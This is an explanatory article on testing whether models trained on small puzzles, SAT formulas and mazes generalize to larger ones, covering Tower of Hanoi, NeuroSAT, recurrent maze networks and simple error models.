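# Training on small puzzles and testing on larger ones as a check of generalization

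## What a size split is and what it is meant to show

Machine learning researchers usually test a trained model on examples it did not see in training. A good score on new examples of the same kind rules out the possibility that the model only memorized its training set, but the model may still have learned a narrow trick that works on those examples rather than a method for the task. Puzzles that come in different sizes allow a stricter test, in which a researcher trains the model on small puzzles and tests it on larger ones with the same rules. Names for this kind of generalization include length generalization, easy-to-hard generalization and logical extrapolation. The models tested range from small neural networks trained on a single type of puzzle to large language models given the rules in plain text.

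### Instances, generators and simulators

A parametric puzzle has fixed rules and a number that sets its size. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a disk on a smaller one. The size, N, is the number of disks. An instance is one puzzle with a specific N and starting position.

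A program called a generator produces puzzles of any size with their solutions. Some generators make each puzzle first and then solve it. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, did this for several puzzles with breadth-first search, which tries every position one move from the start, then every position two moves away, and so on until it finds a shortest solution. Other generators build each puzzle from a solution. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, fill a six-by-six board with random digits, apply a sequence of row, column and block moves, and set the resulting board as the target, so at least one solution exists.

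A simulator marks a proposed solution by playing it out and checking every move against the rules. For *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple built a Hanoi simulator that checks that the named pegs exist, that the source peg holds a disk, that the disk being moved is on top, and that it will not land on a smaller one. After the last move, the simulator compares the position with the goal. It accepts any valid solution, including one with needless moves, but a single illegal move fails the whole attempt.

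### The same-size test and the size split

Suppose a researcher trains a model on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 3 to 7 disks. In a same-size test, she holds back some of these puzzles from training and tests the model on them. In a size split, she tests it on puzzles with 8 to 10 disks, so every test puzzle is larger than every training puzzle.

The same-size test is especially weak for Hanoi because there are so few instances to hold out. For a given number of disks, instances differ only in their starting and target pegs, so each size has six. A model that has seen five of the six at seven disks can solve the sixth by renaming the pegs. Mannem and colleagues trained on sizes 1 to 7, which have only 42 instances in total, and tested on sizes 8 to 10. Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025), in *To Infinity and Beyond*, increased the number of possible instances by giving the disks random sizes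 between 1 and 100.

A model can do well on held-out data of the training difficulty, which *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) describes as generalizing "in the classical sense", and still do poorly on larger puzzles. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues trained networks on 32-bit strings to work out, for each bit, whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. The networks scored above 99 percent on unseen 32-bit strings. On 40-bit strings, ordinary feed-forward networks of 40 to 48 layers got between 22 and 25 percent right, and much deeper ones, of up to 528 layers, reached 53 percent at best.

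A size split is meant to distinguish what Schwarzschild and colleagues call a scalable method from a memorized mapping from inputs to outputs. A memorized solution to the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi is a list of 127 moves. With the pegs renamed, that list also gives the first 127 moves of the eight-disk solution, but none of the rest. A general method works for any number of disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives one in which the position of the rightmost 1 in the move number, written in binary, tells which disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its rightmost 1 is in the third place from the right, so disk 3 moves. The smallest disk always travels round the pegs in the same direction, and any other disk has only one legal place to go. The number of disks affects only that direction, because the smallest disk goes first to the target peg if the number is odd and to the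 spare peg if it is even.

A size split is also meant to catch shortcuts other than memorized lists. *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes vision models that do well on familiar images and fail on images with more objects. It traces the failure to perceptual shortcuts that a model can learn when it processes the whole image at once, and that stop working as the image gets more crowded.

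Malach and colleagues define length generalization formally. A learning algorithm achieves it if, for any error rate ε and any failure chance δ, there is some size n₀ and some amount of data such that training on sizes up to n₀ yields, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model whose error is at most ε at every size from n₀ upward. No experiment can check every size. A test on 8 to 10 disks checks only three, and it provides weaker evidence about sizes further beyond that range. Generalization is hard even over a finite range. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that models remain difficult to generalize reliably to many times the training size, even with careful tuning.

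### Why failure and success are both ambiguous

A model can score low on larger puzzles for reasons other than lacking a method to solve them. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, receive information about the position of each token (a word or part of one), and a longer input uses positions that never occurred in training. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) lists several ways of encoding position that reduce this "positional overfitting". If changing the encoding fixes the failure, the cause was the encoding rather than the puzzle itself.

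The result of a size split can also depend on computing time. Besides feed-forward networks, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent ones, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. With as many repetitions as in training, the recurrent networks solved only 25 to 35 percent of the 40-bit strings. With more repetitions and the same weights, they solved over 90 percent. A researcher who tested them only at the training depth would have concluded that they had learned nothing general.

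A model may also have a method that is almost right. In *Evolutionary Training and Abstraction Yields Algorithmic Generalization of Neural Computers* (2021), a network with an external memory could learn an update that slightly alters a location it should leave alone. These changes are harmless on short sequences but accumulate on long ones until the output is wrong. A model with a correct plan can still make mistakes while carrying it out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separate planning, which decides the steps, from execution, which performs them, and argue that researchers have often mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning. Failures can also have simpler causes, such as a cap on how much the model may write or a puzzle that has no solution.

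Success on larger puzzles can also be misleading. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) took a recurrent network trained on 9×9 mazes and tested it on mazes up to 99×99. Given enough iterations, it solved every one. But in all its training mazes, the starting cell had only one open neighbour. When the researchers allowed several, accuracy fell to 72 percent even on 9×9 mazes, and the network quickly failed on mazes with loops. Its method worked on larger grids but still depended on an incidental detail of how the training mazes were generated.

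Qi and colleagues conclude that systematic generalization does not require coping with longer sequences, since a model can also recombine known moves in new ways at familiar lengths, and that testing length alone is not sufficient to measure it. They trained seven Transformers on their digit boards, with reference solutions of one to nine moves. The largest model solved 79.6 percent of an ordinary held-out set but only 55.3 percent of a set rich in moves that cancel or hide one another, and the gap remained among solutions no longer than those in training. Their conclusion seems right, because a size split varies only size, and a model can also fail when other things change.

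When a language model is trained on text scraped from the web, researchers do not choose which puzzle sizes it sees, so testing it on increasingly large puzzles only resembles a size split. The model may solve a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi partly because its training text included a ten-disk solution, and it may fail on a rarer puzzle because few examples of it exist online.

### Four puzzles

Four puzzles recur in this field, largely because Shojaee and colleagues used them together. The Tower of Hanoi has a recursive solution for moving N disks from one peg to another, which moves the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk across, then moves the N − 1 disks on top of it. The number of moves, T(N), satisfies T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1 with T(1) = 1, so T(N) = 2^N − 1. No shorter solution exists, because the largest disk cannot move until all the others are on the spare peg.

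Checker jumping uses a row of 2N + 1 cells, with N red checkers on the left, N blue ones on the right, and one empty cell between them. The two colours must swap sides. A checker may slide forward into the empty cell or jump forward into it over one checker of the other colour, but it may never move backward. Every red checker must pass every blue one, which takes N² jumps. Each of the 2N checkers travels N + 1 cells, for a total of 2N² + 2N. The jumps cover two cells each, or 2N² cells, which leaves 2N single-cell slides. The total is therefore N² + 2N moves, or (N + 1)² − 1. Since no checker can move backward, every complete solution has exactly this length.

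In Blocks World, the player rearranges N labelled blocks from one set of stacks into another. Only the top block of a stack can move, either onto another stack or into an empty place. In the version that Shojaee and colleagues used, the blocks start in two stacks and must end up interleaved in a single stack, with a third place as workspace. The length of the shortest solution grows roughly linearly with N.

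In river crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that holds k people and cannot cross empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The solution length depends on both N and k, and some pairs of values have no solution. Mannem and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of crossings by ignoring the rule about agents. The first trip takes k people over, and each later round trip adds at most k − 1, because somebody has to bring the boat back. The bound is therefore 2⌈(2N − k)/(k − 1)⌉ + 1 crossings, where the brackets mean rounding up. For three pairs and a boat for two, the bound is 9 but the real minimum is 11, so the rule about agents adds two crossings.

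| Puzzle | N counts | Shortest solution, in moves | Moves to choose from at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2^N − 1 | at most 3 |
| Checker jumping | checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 | usually 1 to 3 |
| Blocks World | blocks | roughly linear in N | at most 6 with three stacks |
| River crossing | actor-agent pairs | 5 for N = 2 and 11 for N = 3, with k = 2 | up to 21 boatloads for N = 3 and k = 2, before the safety rule |

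### Size, solution length and search

When N grows, the input may get longer, the solution may get longer, and finding the solution may take more search, but these don't necessarily increase at the same rate. For example, going from 8 to 12 disks in the Tower of Hanoi adds four items to the puzzle's description and 3,840 moves to its solution. For a solver that knows the binary rule or the recursion, each move is still as easy to choose as before.

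A solver without any such rule has to search a tree of moves. *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact* (2025) gives the usual worst-case estimate, in which the number of positions to try grows roughly as b^m, where b is the branching factor (the number of options at each step) and m is the depth of the tree. For Hanoi, this number is large. According to *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, planning programs around 2002 tended to fail above 15 disks because the search space grew too large, although the recursive procedure fits in a few lines of code.

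Unlike Tower of Hanoi, river crossing has short solutions but many possible boatloads at each crossing, and its safety rule concerns everyone on the bank. Shojaee and colleagues point out that the search space for an 11-move crossing is still far smaller than that for a 255-move Hanoi solution. Counting positions supports this. Six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, have at most 128 arrangements, while eight disks on three pegs have 6,561. But this comparison applies to a solver that searches. A solver that has memorized the Hanoi rule doesn't need to search for the Hanoi solution, so it may well find the crossing puzzle harder.

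A size split can test a model on larger puzzles without requiring longer solutions. In the Blocks World instances of Mannem and colleagues, the average shortest solution is about 9.1 moves at seven blocks, 9.2 at eight and 8.4 at ten. This is probably because the generator draws 300 random candidates per size, searches each one only up to a limit, and keeps the first 100 it solves, which favours short solutions. *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) describes a maze generator that picks the two end points at random, so a large maze can also have a short path.

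### Difficulty splits

Some puzzles, such as chess problems, vary in difficulty but not in size, since the board is always eight by eight. A difficulty split uses the easier instances for training and the harder ones for testing, as ranked by some measure other than size. Schwarzschild and colleagues used ratings from the chess website Lichess, where a puzzle's rating rises or falls according to which players solve it. They trained on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested on 100,000 rated above that. Sudoku puzzles can be split in a similar way by their number of blank cells. *DART* (2026), a paper on training recurrent networks, counts an instance as harder if its shortest solution is longer, and by that standard a grid with half its cells blank is harder than one with 30 percent blank.

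Keeping the board fixed gives the input the same shape in training and testing, so a failure cannot come from input positions the network never saw. But a chess rating is a less clear measure of size than a count of disks or bits, because it reflects how hard people find a puzzle. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledged that it may be a poor stand-in for the computation a puzzle needs. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which also split chess puzzles by rating, warns that puzzles easy for humans can be hard for models and the reverse. It adds that a rating covers a whole sequence of moves, while the models there predicted only the first.

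### The simplest error model

Long solutions raise a problem of their own, which a little arithmetic makes plain. Let e be the per-move error rate, the chance that a model gets any one move wrong, and let L be the number of moves. If every move carries the same risk, if errors are independent of one another, and if the model never repairs a mistake, then

success = (1 − e)^L.

Sinha et al. and Mannem et al. both use this formula and treat its assumptions as simplifications. For a model that makes one error per thousand moves, the formula gives the following results on the Tower of Hanoi.

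| Disks | Moves | Chance of a flawless solution at e = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The imagined model applies the same method with the same reliability at every size, but the solutions double in length with each disk, so a chart of success against number of disks appears to show a breakdown somewhere around ten. The chance of success falls to one half at about 0.69/e moves, where e is the error rate per move, so halving the error rate gains only one disk. Twenty disks take just over a million moves, as *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) points out, and an even chance of finishing them would require an error rate of about one in 1.5 million.

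A low error rate per move is a much weaker explanation for failure when solutions are short. By the formula, a model with the same error rate would complete the 11 crossings for three pairs about 99 percent of the time. To fail half the time, it would have to get about 6 percent of its moves wrong, which suggests that it has trouble with the moves themselves.

The formula can serve as a baseline for a size split. Under these assumptions, a model that solves 88 percent of seven-disk instances has an error rate of about 0.001 and should solve 36 percent of ten-disk instances. A score near 36 percent would not be evidence against a general method. If the model failed all 25 of 25 ten-disk attempts, random slips at that rate would be a poor explanation, since they would produce that result in only about one in 70,000 sets of 25 attempts. Either the error rate rose with the size or length of the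 task, or something other than random slips contributed to the failures.

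## Satisfiability formulas with more variables

The solution to a satisfiability problem is a list of true and false values, one for each variable, rather than a sequence of moves. The problem's size is the number of variables. In an early size split, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network, NeuroSAT, on formulas with 10 to 40 variables and then ran it on formulas with as many as 200 (*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*).

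### A formula with three variables

A formula consists of clauses, and a clause consists of literals. A literal is a variable or its negation. A clause is true if at least one of its literals is true, and a formula is true if all its clauses are. The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true, and to find one if it exists. Selsam and colleagues give this example with three variables:

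(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃).

The first clause fails only when all three variables are false, and the second only when all three are true. The other six of the eight possible assignments satisfy the formula.

In a formula with three variables, any clause that uses all three rules out exactly one of the eight assignments. Seven different clauses of this kind leave a single solution, and adding the eighth makes the formula unsatisfiable. A person can check eight assignments by hand, but 40 variables have about a trillion assignments and 200 variables have about 10^60.

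### How NeuroSAT works

NeuroSAT represents a formula as a graph, with one node for each literal and one for each clause. The example above has six literal nodes and two clause nodes. Edges connect each clause to the literals in it, and a second kind of edge connects each literal to its negation. Every node holds a list of 128 numbers. At the start, all literal nodes have the same list, and all clause nodes share another.

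The network then updates these numbers in rounds. In the first half of a round, each clause node adds up messages from its literals and computes new numbers from the sum. In the second half, each literal node does the same with messages from its clauses, and also uses the numbers of its negation. All literals share one set of learned weights and all clauses share another, so a network trained on 40 variables can run on 200 without changes. Renaming the variables or reordering the clauses does not change the answer. NeuroSAT therefore avoids the problem that Transformers have with unfamiliar positions in longer inputs.

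After the last round, a small separate network turns each literal's numbers into a single score, its vote. The average vote determines whether NeuroSAT answers "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". In training, NeuroSAT ran for 26 rounds on each formula and received only the correct answer, never a satisfying assignment.

NeuroSAT learned to find satisfying assignments anyway. When it correctly answers "satisfiable", the votes stay weakly negative for several rounds and then suddenly turn strongly positive. The literals' lists of numbers then form two clusters, which usually separate the true literals from the false ones. Selsam and colleagues could try both ways of labeling the clusters and check each resulting assignment against the formula. On unsatisfiable formulas, the votes stay weakly negative for as long as the network runs. When NeuroSAT answers "unsatisfiable", it has therefore failed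 to find a solution but has not proved that none exists.

### Pairs that differ in one literal

To make the training data, a generator adds random clauses one at a time and calls a conventional solver after each. It stops as soon as the formula becomes unsatisfiable, then makes a copy with one literal in the last clause negated. The copy must be satisfiable because the earlier clauses had at least one solution, and every such solution made all the literals in the last clause false, so negating any one of them makes that clause true. In the three-variable case, negating a literal in the eighth clause makes that clause a duplicate of one of the other seven, so the assignment it had ruled out is a solution again.

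The pairs prevent the network from succeeding by counting clauses and variables. Each added clause can only remove solutions, so ordinary random formulas with many clauses per variable are mostly unsatisfiable. A network could score well on them by estimating the ratio of clauses to variables, without learning any logic. The two formulas in a pair have the same number of clauses and the same variables in the same places, so a network that only counted would get exactly half of them right. At 40 variables, the two formulas differ in one literal out of about a thousand. Selsam and colleagues also tried an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, and could not get it above 50 percent accuracy even on its training set.

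The researchers also trained the NeuroSAT architecture on formulas in which every unsatisfiable example contained one of three small contradictions. This network classified 100 percent of its test set correctly, apparently by recognizing the three patterns, and they did not expect it to handle other contradictions. Judged on formulas the same size as those used in training, it would have ranked above NeuroSAT, which scored 85 percent on its own test set.

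### Results at 40 and 200 variables

On unseen formulas with 40 variables, NeuroSAT correctly classified 96 percent of the unsatisfiable formulas and 73 percent of the satisfiable ones. It produced a valid assignment for 70 percent of the satisfiable ones. The last figure is the most useful for comparing sizes, because a valid assignment for a large formula is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

At 200 variables, NeuroSAT solved under 10 percent of the satisfiable formulas when run for the 26 rounds used in training, and 25 percent when run for four times as many. Extra rounds had also helped the recurrent networks on longer bit strings. Selsam and colleagues conclude that NeuroSAT had learned "generic procedural knowledge". The result supports this conclusion, since no memorized list could cover formulas of this size, but the procedure still failed on three quarters of them.

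When run for 512 rounds, NeuroSAT also solved 85 percent of 4,888 satisfiable formulas that encoded problems such as colouring a ten-node graph. These formulas had on average more than two and a half times as many clauses as the 40-variable ones. The extra rounds make a direct comparison unfair, but the result suggests that bigger formulas aren't always harder.

### Why the number of variables is a poor measure of difficulty

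The difficulty of random formulas with three literals per clause (random 3-SAT) depends strongly on the ratio of clauses to variables. According to *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (2008), some computer scientists in the 1980s thought that problems like satisfiability were easy on average, because hard examples were difficult to find. In the early 1990s, researchers found hard examples at ratios near 4.25. More recent estimates put the critical ratio at 4.267. Nearly all large formulas are satisfiable below this ratio and unsatisfiable above it.

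*A New Look at the Easy-Hard-Easy Pattern of Combinatorial Search Difficulty* gives the usual explanation for the peak. A formula with few clauses has many solutions, so a search soon finds one. When there are many clauses, wrong choices quickly lead to contradictions, and the solver can abandon them early. Near the critical ratio, solutions are rare and contradictions take longer to appear. *Microscopic Structure of Random 3-SAT* (2026) adds that the peak comes from averaging over satisfiable formulas, which get harder as clauses are added, and unsatisfiable ones, which get easier.

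The average number of solutions gives a rough estimate of where random formulas change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. A random clause with three literals is true under 7/8 of all assignments, so a formula with N variables and M clauses has on average 2^N × (7/8)^M solutions. This average falls to one when M/N = ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. The real threshold is lower because a few formulas with very many solutions raise the average.

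A formula with 40 variables and 170 clauses has a ratio of 4.25, close to the peak. With 200 variables and the same 170 clauses, the ratio is 0.85 and the formula is easy. *Targeting Clause Type Distributions* (2026) notes that a classical algorithm, survey propagation, can solve formulas with more than 100,000 variables below the critical ratio. It reports tests on formulas of only 1,000 variables, generated around hidden solutions. For many generator settings, the standard search program WalkSAT solved none of 100 formulas, with 100 attempts at each.

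When a model is trained on small formulas and tested on larger ones, the clause-to-variable ratio and the number of literals per clause should be the same at every size. Even then, small and large formulas are not fully comparable. As the ratio rises, small formulas shift from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable more gradually than large ones, and the midpoint of the shift is at a different ratio. Generating formulas in pairs, one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable, helps because it keeps the share of satisfiable formulas at one half.

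NeuroSAT's generator roughly meets these conditions because it stops adding clauses to a formula once the formula becomes unsatisfiable. In *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025) used the same generator to make test sets that average 5.7 clauses per variable at 40 variables and 5.4 at 400. These ratios are above 4.267 because the clauses vary in length and average more than four literals, and a longer clause rules out fewer assignments. A change in the ratio is therefore unlikely to explain NeuroSAT's decline between 40 and 200 variables.

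### Later learned solvers

Mojžíšek and colleagues trained two versions of a simplified NeuroSAT, one on formulas with 3 to 40 variables and one on formulas with 10 to 100. They allowed up to 100 rounds in testing. The table gives the share of satisfiable formulas that each version solved.

| Variables in test formulas | Trained on up to 40 | Trained on up to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 79.0% | 81.2% |
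| 100 | 48.3% | 58.7% |
| 200 | 17.0% | 68.2% |
| 400 | 3.0% | 36.5% |

Training on larger formulas helped most at the sizes furthest beyond the first version's range. The second version did better at 200 variables than at 100, which is odd and a reason to treat the exact figures with caution.

The paper also reports "decision accuracy", which is easy to misread. A formula counts as judged unsatisfiable whenever the network finds no solution, so the network automatically gets the unsatisfiable half of the test set right. The first version's decision accuracy of 51.5 percent at 400 variables therefore corresponds to the 3 percent in the table.

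Mojžíšek and colleagues suggest that these networks work by gradual improvement. The number of unsatisfied clauses falls quickly at first and then slowly, and a run can get stuck with a few still unsatisfied. Such a method can run on a formula of any size without being reliable on large ones. More rounds and several random starts help, but the first version took only 41 rounds on average to solve the few 400-variable formulas it could, so a lack of rounds is probably not the main reason it failed on the rest.

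Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*. They trained NeuroSAT and a successor, QuerySAT, on random formulas with 16 to 256 variables and tested them on larger ones, using the same range of clause-to-variable ratios at every size. They increased the number of rounds in proportion to the number of variables, and trained the networks to satisfy clauses rather than predict whether a formula is satisfiable. They also ran classical programs for comparison. The best of these was Focused Metropolis Search, which repeatedly picks an unsatisfied clause and considers flipping one of its variables.

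Of the 3-SAT formulas of the training sizes that were known to be satisfiable, NeuroSAT solved 84 percent, QuerySAT 92 percent and Focused Metropolis Search, a classical program, nearly all. With four literals per clause, the figures were 48, 67 and 95 percent. These scores somewhat favour Focused Metropolis Search, because longer runs of it identified most of the formulas counted as satisfiable. At 1,024 variables, both networks got worse, while the classical programs remained stable.

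Skenderi and colleagues also estimated, for each solver, the ratio below which it would almost always succeed on very large formulas. For 3-SAT, this threshold was 3.8 for NeuroSAT, 4.1 for QuerySAT and 4.2 for Focused Metropolis Search. The result of a size test therefore depends heavily on the ratio. NeuroSAT would seem to extrapolate well to large formulas with a ratio of 3.5 but not at all to those with a ratio of 4.0.

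Training on the hardest formulas doesn't necessarily solve this. *Structure based SAT dataset for analysing GNN generalisation* (2025) describes a NeuroSAT model trained at a clause-to-variable ratio of 4.7, which the paper gives as the hardest for random 3-SAT. The model was less accurate at that ratio than at any other tested.

Networks of this type also have a limit that more rounds cannot remove. If all literals start with the same numbers, two literals with identical surroundings in the graph keep identical numbers, even when every solution gives them different values. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026) examined 448 satisfiable formulas from solver competitions and found that a network with this limit could solve at most 234. Random starting numbers, which Mojžíšek and colleagues use, can give such literals different numbers.

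### Transformers and language models

Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, trained Transformers to write out the steps of a solver that guesses a value, deduces its consequences and backtracks after a contradiction. They trained some models on formulas with 6 to 10 variables and others on 11 to 15, kept the ratio of clauses to variables between 4.1 and 4.4, and tested on paired formulas with 4 to 20 variables. Accuracy was above 99 percent at the training sizes and fell sharply beyond them. The training formulas used variable names from the full range of 20, so unfamiliar names cannot explain the fall. It might be due to unfamiliar input positions, since each extra variable adds about 17 tokens.

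The same researchers also set a Transformer's weights by hand to carry out this procedure, and it solved every test formula. A Transformer can therefore represent a method that works at all these sizes, but training on small formulas did not produce one. The hand-built model's design fixes a maximum number of variables, and raising that maximum requires more weights.

In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested language models trained on web text, using formulas with at most ten variables and varying the ratio of clauses to variables. They presented each formula as the task of choosing a menu for people with different likes and dislikes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models fell to about 10 percent accuracy near the critical ratio. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did better near that ratio than the other models did on easy formulas.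 The researchers argue that inherent hardness explains the failures better than size does. Their data clearly show an effect of the ratio, but a range of one to ten variables is too narrow to show much about the effect of size.

In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested 12 models on larger formulas. At 75 variables, most of the models answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the formula. Many scored close to 100 percent at 3.5 clauses per variable, and most scored close to zero at 5.0 and above. Testing only at 3.5 would have made many of the models appear able to handle 75 variables.

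Zhang and colleagues then used pairs and counted a success only when a model classified both members correctly. Random guessing succeeds on 25 percent of pairs, and always answering "satisfiable" succeeds on none. GPT-5 succeeded on 79 percent at 25 variables and 35 percent at 50, but only about a fifth of its runs at 50 finished within the time limit, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from faulty reasoning and how much from lack of time. GPT-5 still did very well at 50 variables when each clause had two literals, a version that conventional algorithms solve quickly at any size. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

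The way the pairs were chosen may also make the larger ones differ from the smaller ones in more than size. The unsatisfiable formula in each pair has a clause-to-variable ratio between 3.5 and 4.0, where nearly all random formulas are satisfiable, and unsatisfiable ones become rarer as formulas grow.

### Combining learned models with conventional solvers

Some recent work leaves most of the search to a conventional solver. *SAT-ACT* (2026) trains a model to suggest which variable the solver should set next. Without retraining, the model still reduced search on substantially larger formulas, with 200 to 400 variables. A bad suggestion slows the solver but cannot make its answer wrong.

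Sun and Meel (2026) train language models in *SAT-RL* to translate a puzzle into a program that calls a solver. Part of the reward depends on whether the translated formula is logically equivalent to the original. Because the solver does the searching, a larger puzzle mainly tests whether the model can translate more constraints without a mistake.

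## Larger mazes and larger logic grids

NeuroSAT solved more of the large formulas when it ran for more rounds than in training. Extra rounds have an obvious use in mazes, since a longer route takes longer to trace. Researchers can also vary features of a maze besides its size, and some of these caused more failures than size did.

### The maze task

Schwarzschild and colleagues present each maze as an image with black walls and a coloured square at each end of the route. The network must mark every pixel as on or off the shortest path, and one wrong pixel makes the whole answer wrong.

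A 9×9 maze has only 25 cells, in five rows of five, because its dimensions also count the squares between cells, which are either walls or openings. A 13×13 maze has 49 cells, a 59×59 maze has 900, and a 201×201 maze has 10,201.

The maze generator starts with a wall between every two neighbouring cells. It moves at random from a cell to an unvisited neighbour, removing the wall between them, and backs up when there is none. Because it opens a passage into each cell only once, the passages never form a loop, and exactly one route connects any two cells.

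### Repeating one block of layers

A feed-forward network sends the image through a fixed series of layers, each with its own weights. In the basic version, each layer combines each pixel with its eight neighbours, so information travels at most one pixel per layer. Adding layers after training would not help with a larger maze, because the new layers would have no trained weights.

A recurrent network uses one block of layers again and again. An initial layer, p, turns the maze x into a set of numbers for each pixel, called features. The block, r, takes these features and produces new ones of the same shape, which go back into the same block. After m iterations, a few final layers, h, turn the features into an answer:

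answer = h(r^m(p(x))).

A researcher can train the network with a small m and then raise m for larger mazes without changing any weights. The layers also use the same weights at every pixel, so the network accepts an image of any size.

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent and feed-forward networks on 50,000 mazes of size 9×9 and tested them on 10,000 of size 13×13. Both kinds solved over 97 percent of unseen 9×9 mazes. On the larger mazes, with 44 layers each, the recurrent networks solved 30 percent and the feed-forward networks 23 percent. Deeper recurrent networks, trained with 20 iterations, solved about half of the larger mazes, and over 70 percent when they ran for five more iterations.

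The researchers also looked at the network's answer after each iteration. In one example, the answer showed two possible routes by the fourth iteration and only the correct one by the seventh. By the ninth, a few pixels had flipped, making the answer wrong again.

### Overthinking and two remedies

In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues call the loss of accuracy when a network runs for too many iterations "overthinking". On 13×13 mazes, recurrent networks of the original design reached 86 percent accuracy at about 40 iterations, then got much worse as they continued. Taking the answer from the iteration in which the network was most confident, as the 2021 experiments did, helped only slightly.

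Two features of the original design make overthinking likely. The network receives the maze only once, at the start, and after that the block's only input is its own previous output. If an iteration distorts some detail of the maze, later iterations cannot recover it. Training also evaluates the answer only after a fixed number of iterations, so the block never learns to keep a finished solution unchanged.

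Bansal and colleagues changed both. Their first change, called recall, feeds the original maze into the block at every iteration, alongside the current features. The other, progressive training, works as follows:

1. Pick a random number n and run the network for n iterations without adjusting any weights.
2. Treat the resulting features as a new starting point and run the network for another random number of iterations, k.
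3. Adjust the weights to make the answer after those k iterations more accurate.

Because n and k vary, the block cannot learn a routine that depends on the iteration number and must learn to improve whatever partial solution it receives. The full training objective is a weighted average of this progressive loss and the ordinary loss, which is computed from the answer after 30 iterations.

The researchers tested whether recall worked as intended by letting networks work on a 13×13 maze for 50 iterations and then replacing their features with features from a different maze. Networks without recall never solved the original maze after the swap, while networks with recall solved 97 percent of the mazes, and those that also had progressive training solved all of them.

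*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) re-tested one of the released networks on 32 mazes per size. From iteration 25 through iteration 120, the network solved every 9×9 maze, so it did not overthink at that size. It needed more iterations for larger mazes, since it last changed its answer for a pixel at iteration 6.2 on average in 9×9 mazes and 19.7 in 33×33 mazes.

### Results at 59×59 and 201×201

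Bansal and colleagues trained all their maze networks on 9×9 mazes. They also trained networks on 32-bit strings and tested them on 512-bit strings, using the task from the 2021 experiments of tracking whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even. Each figure below is the accuracy at the best iteration, which makes networks that overthink look better than they are.

| Network | 13×13 mazes | 59×59 mazes | 512-bit strings |
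|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 38.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Recurrent | 85.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Recurrent, progressive training | 86.1% | 0% | 11.3% |
| Recurrent, recall | 99.9% | 82.7% | 96.2% |
| Recurrent, recall and progressive training | 99.9% | 97.3% | 97.1% |

Recall made the largest difference. Progressive training mattered more for mazes than for bit strings, where it mainly halved the number of iterations needed.

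A test on moderately larger puzzles can be misleading about performance on much larger ones. In a preliminary experiment, networks trained with an objective that penalized slow solutions solved 93.8 percent of 33×33 mazes but none at 59×59.

The network with both changes solved 74 of 100 mazes at 201×201 when run for 2,000 iterations. Of the 26 failures, 20 had one wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven. The simple error model for long solutions also applies here, with pixels in place of moves. A 201×201 image has 10.8 times as many pixels as a 59×59 one, so if the chance of an error per pixel stayed the same, the 97.3 percent accuracy at 59×59 would fall to 0.973^10.8, or 74 percent. The close match is partly luck, since a test on 100 mazes has a margin of error of several points, but it suggests that the network's method worked about as well on the larger mazes. The researchers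 also show a network solving one 801×801 maze in 20,000 iterations.

Two choices probably raised these averages. The researchers left out any network with a training accuracy below 99 percent, which removed one in five of the maze networks with recall. This rule uses only training data, but it limits the averages to successful training runs. For the bit strings, they also chose the network's width and the number of training iterations based on accuracy on 512-bit strings, the size used in the test.

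Esteves, Vasco and Melo (2024), in *NeuralSolver*, trained ten networks of the same design with different random seeds. With recall and progressive training, the networks solved an average of 91 percent of 59×59 mazes, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Nine nearly perfect networks and one that solved about 13 percent would produce these figures, so the average doesn't mean that a typical network fails on one maze in eleven.

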